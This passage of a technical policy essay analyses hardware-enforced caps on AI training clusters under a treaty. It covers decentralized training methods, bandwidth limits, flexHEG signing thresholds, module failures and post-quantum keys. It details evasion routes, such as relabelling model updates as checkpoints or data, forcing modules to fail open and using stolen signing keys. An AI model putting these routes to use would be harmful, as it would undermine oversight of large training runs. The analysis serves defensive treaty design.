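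2. Each pod subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference records the combined effect of all H steps.
3. The pods average their differences. With M pods, the average is Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θ_m), where θ_old is the starting weights and θ_m is the weights that pod m reached.
4. An "outer" optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the starting weights. Every pod loads the result and begins again.

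Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two pods move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. Subtracting 0.07 from 1.00 gives 0.93, the plain average of the two results. DiLoCo's outer optimizer has momentum, so it moves the weight further if earlier updates went the same way. Using momentum produces much better models than plain averaging.

DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H, but each pod still sends its whole update at once. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times. The pods keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short.

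Compression reduces the traffic further. When Douillard and colleagues rounded the updates of a 2-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per number to 4, its prediction error rose by 0.09%. At 2 bits the error rose by 32%, which they considered unacceptable.

Another method, SparseLoCo, does work with 2-bit numbers. It sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers and adds whatever it left out to the next update (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 for its position, so a block of 4,096 shrinks to 896 bits. The same block would be 146 times larger in 32-bit numbers and 73 times larger in 16-bit numbers.

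### What developers have trained this way

INTELLECT-1, one of the first large runs, trained a 10-billion-parameter model in 2024 on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. It alternated about 38 minutes of computing with 8 minutes of synchronization. Three runs in 2026 went further.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Hardware | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | 82% |
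| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Not given | 8 groups of TPUs in 4 US regions | Close to a single-site run |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 sites with at least 8 B200s each | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 48 A100s in 5 US data centers | 82% |

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence, because its developers completed the training over ordinary internet connections. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as much text. The comparison is loose because the data differed, and LLaMA-2 was old by then. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a little old-fashioned for 2026.

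Lidin and colleagues report that each 20 minutes of computing required 70 seconds of communication, with sites limited to sending 110 Mb/s and receiving 500 Mb/s. These figures are hard to reconcile, because one update is about 2 GB at their compression settings and would take 143 seconds to send at 110 Mb/s. Receiving the other 19 sites' updates at 500 Mb/s would take another ten minutes. The connections were probably faster than the stated limits. Even so, each site had to send and receive only about 39 GB per round, an average of 0.03 GB/s. A single H100's NIC can send data more than a thousand times as fast.

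Orion-100B splits the model itself across distant machines. Each of 16 GPUs holds a few layers and passes activations, compressed 64-fold, to the next. Training ran about 65% as fast as on the same hardware in one place, according to the developer's report (Cruz, *Orion-100B*). The run lasted only two days, so it shows that training this way is possible but not that it produces a good model. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a framework for training models of more than 100 billion parameters over slow links, in *DiLoCoX*. Orion matters for a treaty because a model too large for one pod's memory could still train across several.

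Google's test used connections of 2–5 Gb/s. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), the company's announcement, reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The technical paper calls that comparison somewhat contrived, since nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run. The paper's simulation is a fairer comparison. For a 5-billion-parameter model trained at eight sites with one-second steps, conventional training needed 198 Gb/s to keep the accelerators computing 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needed 0.84 Gb/s.

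Researchers disagree about how much DiLoCo reduces model quality. Douillard and colleagues compared ordinary training with eight-group DiLoCo on models of up to 9 billion parameters. At 9 billion, DiLoCo did about as well as ordinary training, scoring 68.0% against 67.8% on text tests and 55.3% against 56.2% on image tests. They report that *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found a variant of DiLoCo worse than ordinary training.

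Two papers draw different conclusions from a scaling study by Charles and colleagues. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites it as evidence that DiLoCo can outperform ordinary training in some settings and improves with model size. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses it to calculate that going from one group to eight is equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of a frontier model.

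At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models. Epoch AI thought bandwidth was unlikely to be the obstacle, but doubted that small companies and volunteers could gather enough chips this decade. A state trying to evade a treaty's cap would not have that problem, because it would already own the chips. It could also use a few large pods joined by good fiber instead of many small sites on the public internet.

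### A cap for a trillion-parameter model

A 16-bit update for a trillion-parameter model is 2 TB. The table shows how long a pod of 256 chips would take to send it under the 1 GB/s fixed-set limit that Ansari criticizes, both if the limit applied to each chip and if it applied to the whole pod.

| Limit | 16-bit update (2 TB) | 4-bit update (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s per chip | 8 seconds | 2 seconds |
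| 1 GB/s for the whole pod | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |

These times matter only relative to the interval between updates, which a recent training run helps to estimate. Marin, an open research project, began training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the project planned to use 11 of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks, or 792 GPUs, for about three months and perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 430 trillion operations per second per GPU.

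Suppose the trillion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses 40 billion parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 256 of these GPUs could process about 460,000 tokens a second. If each step used 4 million tokens, 100 steps would take a little over 14 minutes.

A full exchange also involves more data than one update. If M pods add up their updates around a ring, the bandwidth each needs in order to finish before the next exchange is

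B = 2((M − 1)/M)S / (Ht)

Here S is the size of the update, H is the number of steps between exchanges, and t is the time per step. With eight pods and 4-bit updates, each pod needs 1.75 × 500 GB / 865 s, or about 1 GB/s. A limit of 1 GB/s per pod would barely slow the run, provided the pods kept training while they exchanged data. With 16-bit updates, the exchange would take 58 minutes and the run would take four times as long. A limit of 1 GB/s per chip would have almost no effect, because even the uncompressed exchange would take only 14 seconds.

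A bandwidth cap therefore has to apply to the whole pod and be far below 1 GB/s. With SparseLoCo's settings, an update for this model would shrink to 27 GB. Each pod would receive seven of them, 191 GB in all, which needs only 0.22 GB/s. To make a large run take about 100 times as long, which is the target, the cap would have to be about 2.2 MB/s for all 256 chips together. If the pods exchanged updates every 500 steps instead of every 100, the cap would have to be a fifth of that.

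Such a cap would interfere with ordinary work. At four bytes per token, the pod's training text arrives at 1.9 MB/s, so the cap would leave almost no margin. Loading the model's weights would take more than ten days. Serving customers at normal scale would be impossible, since Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for a data center answering requests implies about 100 MB/s of output from every 256 GPUs. The calculation behind the cap assumes that SparseLoCo works on a trillion-parameter model, which nobody has shown, but treaty negotiators who set a higher cap would be relying on it not working at that scale.

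### Data that must cross a closed boundary

A key gate blocks readable traffic between pods at any speed, so it doesn't require choosing a bandwidth limit. But training data, checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and users' requests still have to cross each pod's boundary, and they pass through ordinary servers that the owner controls. The owner could label a model update as a checkpoint to export it from one pod, then label it as training data to load it into another.

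Petrie and Aarne address the same problem in a flexHEG design for counting the total operations behind a model. Each module keeps a list of every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data, with the number of operations each has performed, and sends the list along with the data. The receiving module adds any accelerators missing from its own list and keeps the higher count for those on both lists. If one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the list gives the correct total of 3,000. A single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and give 5,000. For a million accelerators the list takes about 30 MB, which is small compared with the data they exchange.

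The count is useless if an owner can bring in the results of earlier work as fresh data with no history. Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to prevent this:

- **Logging:** small amounts of unexplained data may enter freely, but the module records how much, so that they cannot add up to a large amount unnoticed.
- **Auditing:** the module records a hash of the incoming data. An auditor who has inspected the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, signs a statement that it is human-made and matches the hash.
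- **Delay:** the module accepts data only if its hash was already public some time earlier, for example on a blockchain.

Petrie and Aarne illustrate the effect of a delay with successive runs. Suppose the hardware halts any run at 10²⁶ operations, and an owner who wants 10²⁷ keeps restarting from the last checkpoint. If the hardware delays outside data by three months, the owner must wait nine times between the ten runs, which adds 27 months to the training time. Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and 30 months. Either delay would be a serious obstacle in a field that moves as quickly as AI.

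For pods training at the same time, they suggest that a delay of a few seconds might be enough, and the module could create it by buffering data. This would hamper ordinary training but hardly affect DiLoCo. If pods exchanged updates every 14 minutes and waited for each one, a ten-second delay would slow them by about 1%. Google's version applies updates two steps late by design, so with nine-second steps it could absorb the whole ten-second delay.

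A delay of about a day would make the run 100 times longer. Publishing the hash a day in advance would have the same effect as a buffer. Developers prepare most training data long before they use it, so the burden would be small. The owner's best response would be to train for a day, or about 10,000 steps, between updates. Epoch AI reports good results for DiLoCo with up to 500 steps between updates, but nobody knows how much quality would suffer at 10,000.

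Logging works well for a pod that trains only on text. In the example above, the pod reads about 1.6 GB of text between exchanges, while the compressed updates from seven other pods come to 191 GB. An owner who replaced all the text with hidden updates would need more than 100 times the normal interval to complete each exchange. Images and video would provide far more room for hidden data.

Checkpoints need a separate rule, because the difference between two successive checkpoints is what DiLoCo pods exchange. Petrie and colleagues propose letting backups leave at full speed only if the same cluster can decrypt them. This would work for saved copies but not for a finished model, which has to move to other machines before anyone can use it. A treaty could allow one such transfer after an inspection.

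Auditing has the weakest basis of the three. Many training sets now include synthetic text, which made up about a fifth of the high-quality data in the last phase of Covenant-72B's pretraining. A rule that allowed only human-made data would therefore disrupt lawful work. If auditors accepted synthetic data, they would have to identify the model that produced it and count that model's operations too.

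### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning is harder to confine to a pod. A model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The machines that generate the attempts need updated weights, but they send back only text and scores and exchange no gradients with one another. Epoch AI notes that generation can use weights from two to five training steps earlier, so the machines can keep working while new weights arrive.

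INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized example Epoch AI found, combined the output of more than 800 machines to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts used four times as much computation as those doing the training. The model's weights take up 64 GB at 16 bits each, which a pod limited to 1 GB/s could receive in about a minute.

This traffic closely resembles ordinary commercial traffic. Weights go out to inference pods and text comes back whenever a company runs reinforcement learning or has a model produce text for later training. A key gate between training pods would not prevent either one. A day's delay would hamper reinforcement learning if a training step took minutes, because the model would be training on attempts hundreds of steps out of date, but it would not stop a company from producing synthetic data in advance.

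These activities also account for a growing share of the work. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* expects that much of the computation in a very large future run would go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread across sites than pretraining. A cap on training clusters would leave that share unrestricted unless inspectors also counted operations in inference pods. Automatic classification could help them find undeclared work, but Ansari warns that it becomes less accurate when an owner splits training across several providers.

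Small pods do little harm to inference. A trillion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers fits in the memory of 25 H100s, and each copy can answer requests without contacting the others. A treaty could therefore give inference pods a low cap on chips and a high limit on bandwidth to users, and give training pods more chips but tightly control the traffic across their boundary. It would then have to stop owners from training in the inference pods, since 100 MB/s is about half of what the compressed trillion-parameter run needs.

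### How large a pod should be

Smaller pods waste more of an evader's computation, though the waste grows slowly. Epoch AI estimates the waste at a factor of 1.5 for eight groups and extrapolates to a factor of six for 10,000. The table applies this trend to an owner who wants to train one model on 16,384 accelerators despite the cap.

| Chips per pod | Pods | Extra computation needed | Equivalent accelerators in one cluster |
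|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 1.3 times | 12,500 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.7 times | 9,500 |
| 256 | 64 | 2.3 times | 7,300 |
| 64 | 256 | 3 times | 5,600 |

Making the pods 64 times smaller reduces the evader's remaining computing power by only a little over half. The results of Douillard and colleagues suggest that the real loss could be even smaller, at least for eight pods. Reducing pod size is therefore a weak defense against low-communication training, although it does force an owner to compromise more bridge devices.

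Pod size matters more for what an owner can lawfully do inside a single pod, where any fixed limit on the number of chips allows more training as chips get faster. At the rate planned for Marin, 1,024 GPUs could repeat Covenant-72B's pretraining in under two weeks. In about eight and a half months, they could reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Chips three times as fast could reach it in less than three months. A cap of 256 chips would delay this, but it would also prevent lawful projects like Marin from using their hardware as one cluster. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes that run as the largest conducted in the open.

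Counting the pod's total computing speed, as Petrie and colleagues proposed, accounts for faster chips but not for longer training runs. A pod at half the speed can train the same model in twice the time. The optional time limits in Petrie and Aarne's cluster approvals would help only if the owner could not restart from a checkpoint under a new approval. A cap on speed therefore also needs a count of operations that carries over from one approval to the next.

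A fixed bandwidth cap slows joint training more with each generation of faster chips, unless developers compress their updates further or exchange them less often. If a pod's speed doubles and its model and step size stay the same, it finishes each step in half the time and needs twice the bandwidth to keep up with the other pods.

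## Who issues the keys and what happens when they fail

Petrie and Aarne's protocol can work with either an outside authority that approves each cluster or a table of keys stored on each device. The choice affects how much a country reveals about its computing and how easily other countries can stop it.

### A central authority or a local table

An authority that approves every cluster receives a list of its member devices before work starts. Over several months, those lists would show how many accelerators a country runs together, for how long, and when it starts an unusually large job. The authority can refuse a cluster or limit its bandwidth and duration. It can also exclude a stolen device as soon as it learns of the theft.

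A local table reveals much less, because its publisher knows which devices exist but not which ones are working together. NVIDIA already supports a similar arrangement that lets machines with no outside connection check the identity of its GPUs. However, with a local table, nobody outside can refuse a particular cluster, because the modules enforce only the rules they already contain. They also continue to accept a stolen device until they receive a new table.

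A treaty could combine the two approaches. Modules would form clusters below the cap on their own and need outside approval only for exceptions. States would then have to disclose their largest projects but not their everyday computing.

### How many states must agree

No state is likely to let a rival approve clusters alone, so the flexHEG proposals divide that power among several signers. Each module stores the public keys of n states. It computes a hash of each proposed approval or rule change and accepts the proposal once k different states have signed that hash.

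Suppose three of five states must sign a request. Any three can approve it, and any three can block it, because their refusal leaves only two possible signatures. In general, if k of n states must sign, any k can approve a request and any n − k + 1 can block it. The table assumes that the states decide independently, and that each has a 10% chance of refusing or failing to answer a proper request and a 10% chance of signing an improper one.

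| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | Proper request fails | Improper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |

These figures understate the likelihood of collusion because states have allies. Three allied states out of five could approve any cluster of their own and refuse everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a majority could also pass a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one rival. They expect major states to insist on a veto, so they focus on a design in which every member of a small group must sign each rule change. Smaller states could act together as one member. The drawback is that the group can adopt a new restriction only when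 its least worried member agrees.

Different decisions can require different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within an agreed range. For licences that keep chips running, Aarne and Petrie suggest that one major state's signature could be enough, so disabling a country's chips would require every major state to withhold its signature. That rule would not work for exceptions to the cap, because each major state could approve its own exceptions.

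Vetoes are also dangerous if one state finds a way around its modules while its rivals are still bound by theirs. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of the temptation to cheat. If keeping the treaty is worth 1 to a state, cheating does not pay as long as

W(1 − d)p < 1

W is the value of winning an AI race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and p is the chance that the first state to cheat wins. With W at 1.5 and d at 0.1, a state gains by cheating only if p is above 0.74. If the modules still restrict the other states after one cheats, p is higher. The other states would need to lift the cap on their own chips quickly, but if every state had to sign, the cheater could refuse. If only four of the five signatures were required, the other four states could lift the cap without the cheater.

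### Licences that expire

New rules have no effect if owners can decline to install them. Aarne and Petrie would therefore give each firmware update a limited lifetime, perhaps one month at first and longer once the firmware is stable. The device would track the time with an internal clock and lock down if the update expired without a replacement. Petrie and Aarne describe a related scheme in which devices need a periodic licence that states the oldest firmware version allowed. The licences can arrive by any route, so an isolated data center could receive them through a data diode, which lets data in but not out.

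A three-month licence would let an owner ignore a new rule for up to three months, about as long as Marin's planned training run. Shorter licences would reduce that delay, but disputes and outages could then interrupt lawful work more often.

Expiry also gives each approver leverage over the others, because it can refuse to renew the rules. This is especially dangerous if the approver has secretly removed the restrictions from its own chips. Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough, though, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for a hidden data center. Devices could report their firmware versions, but the state could claim that any missing chips were lost in transit. Another option is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it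 signs, so that the approver cannot issue two conflicting documents. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

Instead of shutting down completely, a device whose licence expires could return to a minimum level of service that nobody can revoke, which Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset. It would allow any computation in a small enough cluster with little outside bandwidth. It would also allow some previously approved work, such as running a model that authorities had found safe. Aarne and Petrie suggest setting the cluster size limit near what a malicious group could assemble from consumer chips anyway. With a NIC-based module, the obvious minimum is a single server or rack, since the module does not control the links inside it.

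A permanent fallback that left some bandwidth available without a licence would weaken the threat to withhold one, because ordinary services could continue while states argued about large training runs. The right level is hard to choose, because enough bandwidth to serve customers may also be enough for low-communication training between many small clusters. Petrie and Aarne add that no one could patch a flaw in the fallback without the owner's cooperation. They expect early devices to lack the feature because it is difficult to build.

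### Replacing parts that break

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, it gives one failure every 18 minutes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and also cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions while training Llama 3. The table scales these rates to 100,000 GPUs, assuming eight per server.

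| Source of the rate | Reported rate | Failures per day at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 29 |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 47 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | 61 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 80 |

Many of these failures need no new hardware. Meta's list of causes includes software bugs and maintenance, and Lablup's most common identified fault, NVLink errors, calls for a GPU reset. A restarted server keeps its place on the approved list, but its modules need new session keys if losing power erased the old ones. If every failure restarted one server, about 230 to 640 modules would need new session keys each day.

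Replacements are rarer. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month. If that means 2–5% of servers, a 100,000-GPU cluster would need 8 to 21 server replacements a day, each day changing the approved list for about 70 to 170 modules.

If every accelerator may send to all the others, each new module has to wrap its session key for 99,999 recipients and unwrap 99,999 keys from them, which takes about 200 seconds at a millisecond per operation. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting 98,000 GPUs after a failure already takes about that long. Standby modules could avoid the wait by exchanging keys in advance.

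The main danger is that an owner will use replacements to enlarge the cluster. A failed accelerator's module may still hold the session keys of every accelerator that sends to it. The owner could report a working accelerator as broken, connect its replacement and keep using both. If the owner did this with every replacement, the cluster would grow by 2–5% a month at IBM's replacement rates.

To prevent this, each request would have to name the device that the new one replaces. The other modules would then delete the old device's key, generate new session keys of their own and withhold them from the old device. Replacing every session key in a fully connected cluster of 100,000 accelerators takes about ten billion key deliveries, so doing this after every failure would be wasteful. One change a day could cover that day's replacements, with the modules preparing new keys in the background.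 Before each change, the owner could keep only the 70 to 170 accelerators retired that day, less than 0.2% of the cluster.

Pre-approved spares would make replacement faster. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use. Salpekar and colleagues keep standby GPUs because finding a replacement can otherwise take up to five minutes. But a spare that already holds the cluster's session keys can read its traffic, so it should count toward the cap. Slower approval is acceptable for parts from a repair workshop. *SIGMA* (2025) puts the time to return a failed server to service at about five hours at best, so an authority that answered within an hour would not be the main delay.

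Brief link faults leave no time for anyone to approve new keys. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) uses ten faults a minute as a conservative worst case for a cluster of 64,000 GPUs. In its simulations of a larger cluster, the slowest exchanges took 20% longer if the network adjusted to a fault within 10 milliseconds, and 260% longer if adjusting took 300 milliseconds. Modules must therefore keep their keys when a link drops. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes an OpenAI training job on 50,000 GPUs that lost about a quarter of its speed during a minute of such faults. The job then recovered without any servers being removed.

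### Failing closed or failing open

Modules can also break or lose contact with the authority. A module that fails closed stops passing traffic, and in ordinary training one missing accelerator stops the whole job. Suppose each module lasts five years on average, the lifetime that *MCCL* (2026) uses to illustrate failures of network links. A cluster of 100,000 would then have 55 module failures a day. Together with the 80 failures a day implied by Salpekar and colleagues' higher rate, these would stop training every 10.7 minutes on average. Since a restart takes about ten minutes at this scale, the cluster would be training only 6% of the time, compared with 44% without the module failures.

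Software developed by Salpekar and colleagues would raise the 6% to about 72%, because it restarts only the group of GPUs containing the fault and reduces the stall to three minutes. The five-year lifetime may also be too pessimistic. Modules would hardly affect training if they were as reliable as Alibaba's links between NICs and switches. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.057% of these links fail each month, or fewer than two a day among 100,000.

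If a module fails open, it passes traffic without encryption, so an owner could escape the cap by breaking the module. Overheating it or cutting its connection to the authority might be enough. If a module fails closed, it blocks traffic, so a rival could halt a country's training by blocking its approvals. A cluster that needed permission for every restart would also be vulnerable to accidental outages, since one to three restarts would occur in an hour at the rates above.

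Under the safest compromise, a module that cannot reach the authority could continue to serve its approved cluster, including after restarts, until its licence expired, but could not admit new devices. A module that detected tampering or could no longer encrypt would stop immediately.

### Stolen and lost keys

The damage from losing a key depends on the key's role and on whether someone steals or destroys it.

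| Key | If someone steals it | If someone destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | The thief can read and forge one sender's traffic until the next key change | The module generates another |
| Device's private key | The thief can unwrap new session keys sent to the device and impersonate it | The owner replaces the module |
| Authority's signing key | The thief can sign false approvals and rule changes | Approvals stop if they require that signature |

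A stolen device key remains useful until the other modules stop accepting it. If they rely on local tables that are updated every three months, that could take three months.

Signing keys are the most dangerous keys to have stolen because a thief could use one to authorize a cluster of any size, or firmware with no cap. The thief could sign the approval on a private computer and load it directly into the modules, leaving no public record. Under a three-of-five rule, one stolen key is not enough. If a state denies an approval, its signature is evidence against it. To show that it did not sign something, the state needs hardware evidence from every device that holds its key, according to Petrie and Aarne.

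Under a unanimity rule, destroying one signing key would block every new update, including one to replace the lost key, and every device would eventually lock down or return to its minimum service. Under a three-of-five rule, the remaining four states could install a new key, but any three states could also remove the other two from the list of signers. Requiring four signatures to change the list would be a reasonable compromise, since the group could still replace one lost key and no three states could take control.

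### Preparing for quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most systems use today. AES with 256-bit keys should remain secure, so the weak points are the delivery of session keys and the signatures on approvals. A spy could record wrapped keys and training traffic now and decrypt both later. This would expose old models but would not let anyone exceed the cap on cluster size. Forged signatures could remove that cap, and Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for updates.

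The US standards agency NIST has standardized ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both are based on hard problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. With ML-KEM, a module would use the recipient's public key to create a shared secret and a message from which only the recipient could recover that secret. The module would then encrypt its session key with the secret. At the highest security level, each ML-KEM message is 1,568 bytes, so messages to 99,999 recipients total about 157 megabytes, which an H100's NIC can send in a few milliseconds.

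In November 2026 Anthropic published a new attack on structured lattices, which its unreleased Claude models had found. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers' group CIRG, says the attack needs a quantum computer and runs in quasi-polynomial time on certain problems. The computation it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential, so larger keys add less security than cryptographers had believed. Against the current standards, the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible, but CIRG expects it to improve.

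Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic sees no real-world risk to today's security. CIRG likewise judges that the attack falls far short of breaking NIST's current standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly.

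That last recommendation is especially important for modules that may guard accelerators into the 2030s, because confidence in a scheme can disappear quickly. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview took a few hours on one server to recover keys that could forge signatures in a small version of HAWK, a scheme NIST was considering but had not standardized. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) lists hardware and firmware among the places where engineers should be able to replace algorithms.

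Most of the module's public-key work can run as firmware on the guarantee processor, so an update could replace ML-KEM without changing the fast AES circuits. The code that checks the signatures on updates is harder to replace, because designers often make part of it permanent to stop attackers from altering it. If attackers broke its signature algorithm, they could forge an update that removes the cap, and a later update could not repair the permanent code. Designers could reduce this risk by requiring two signatures from the start, one based on lattices and one on hash functions, so attackers would have to break both schemes.
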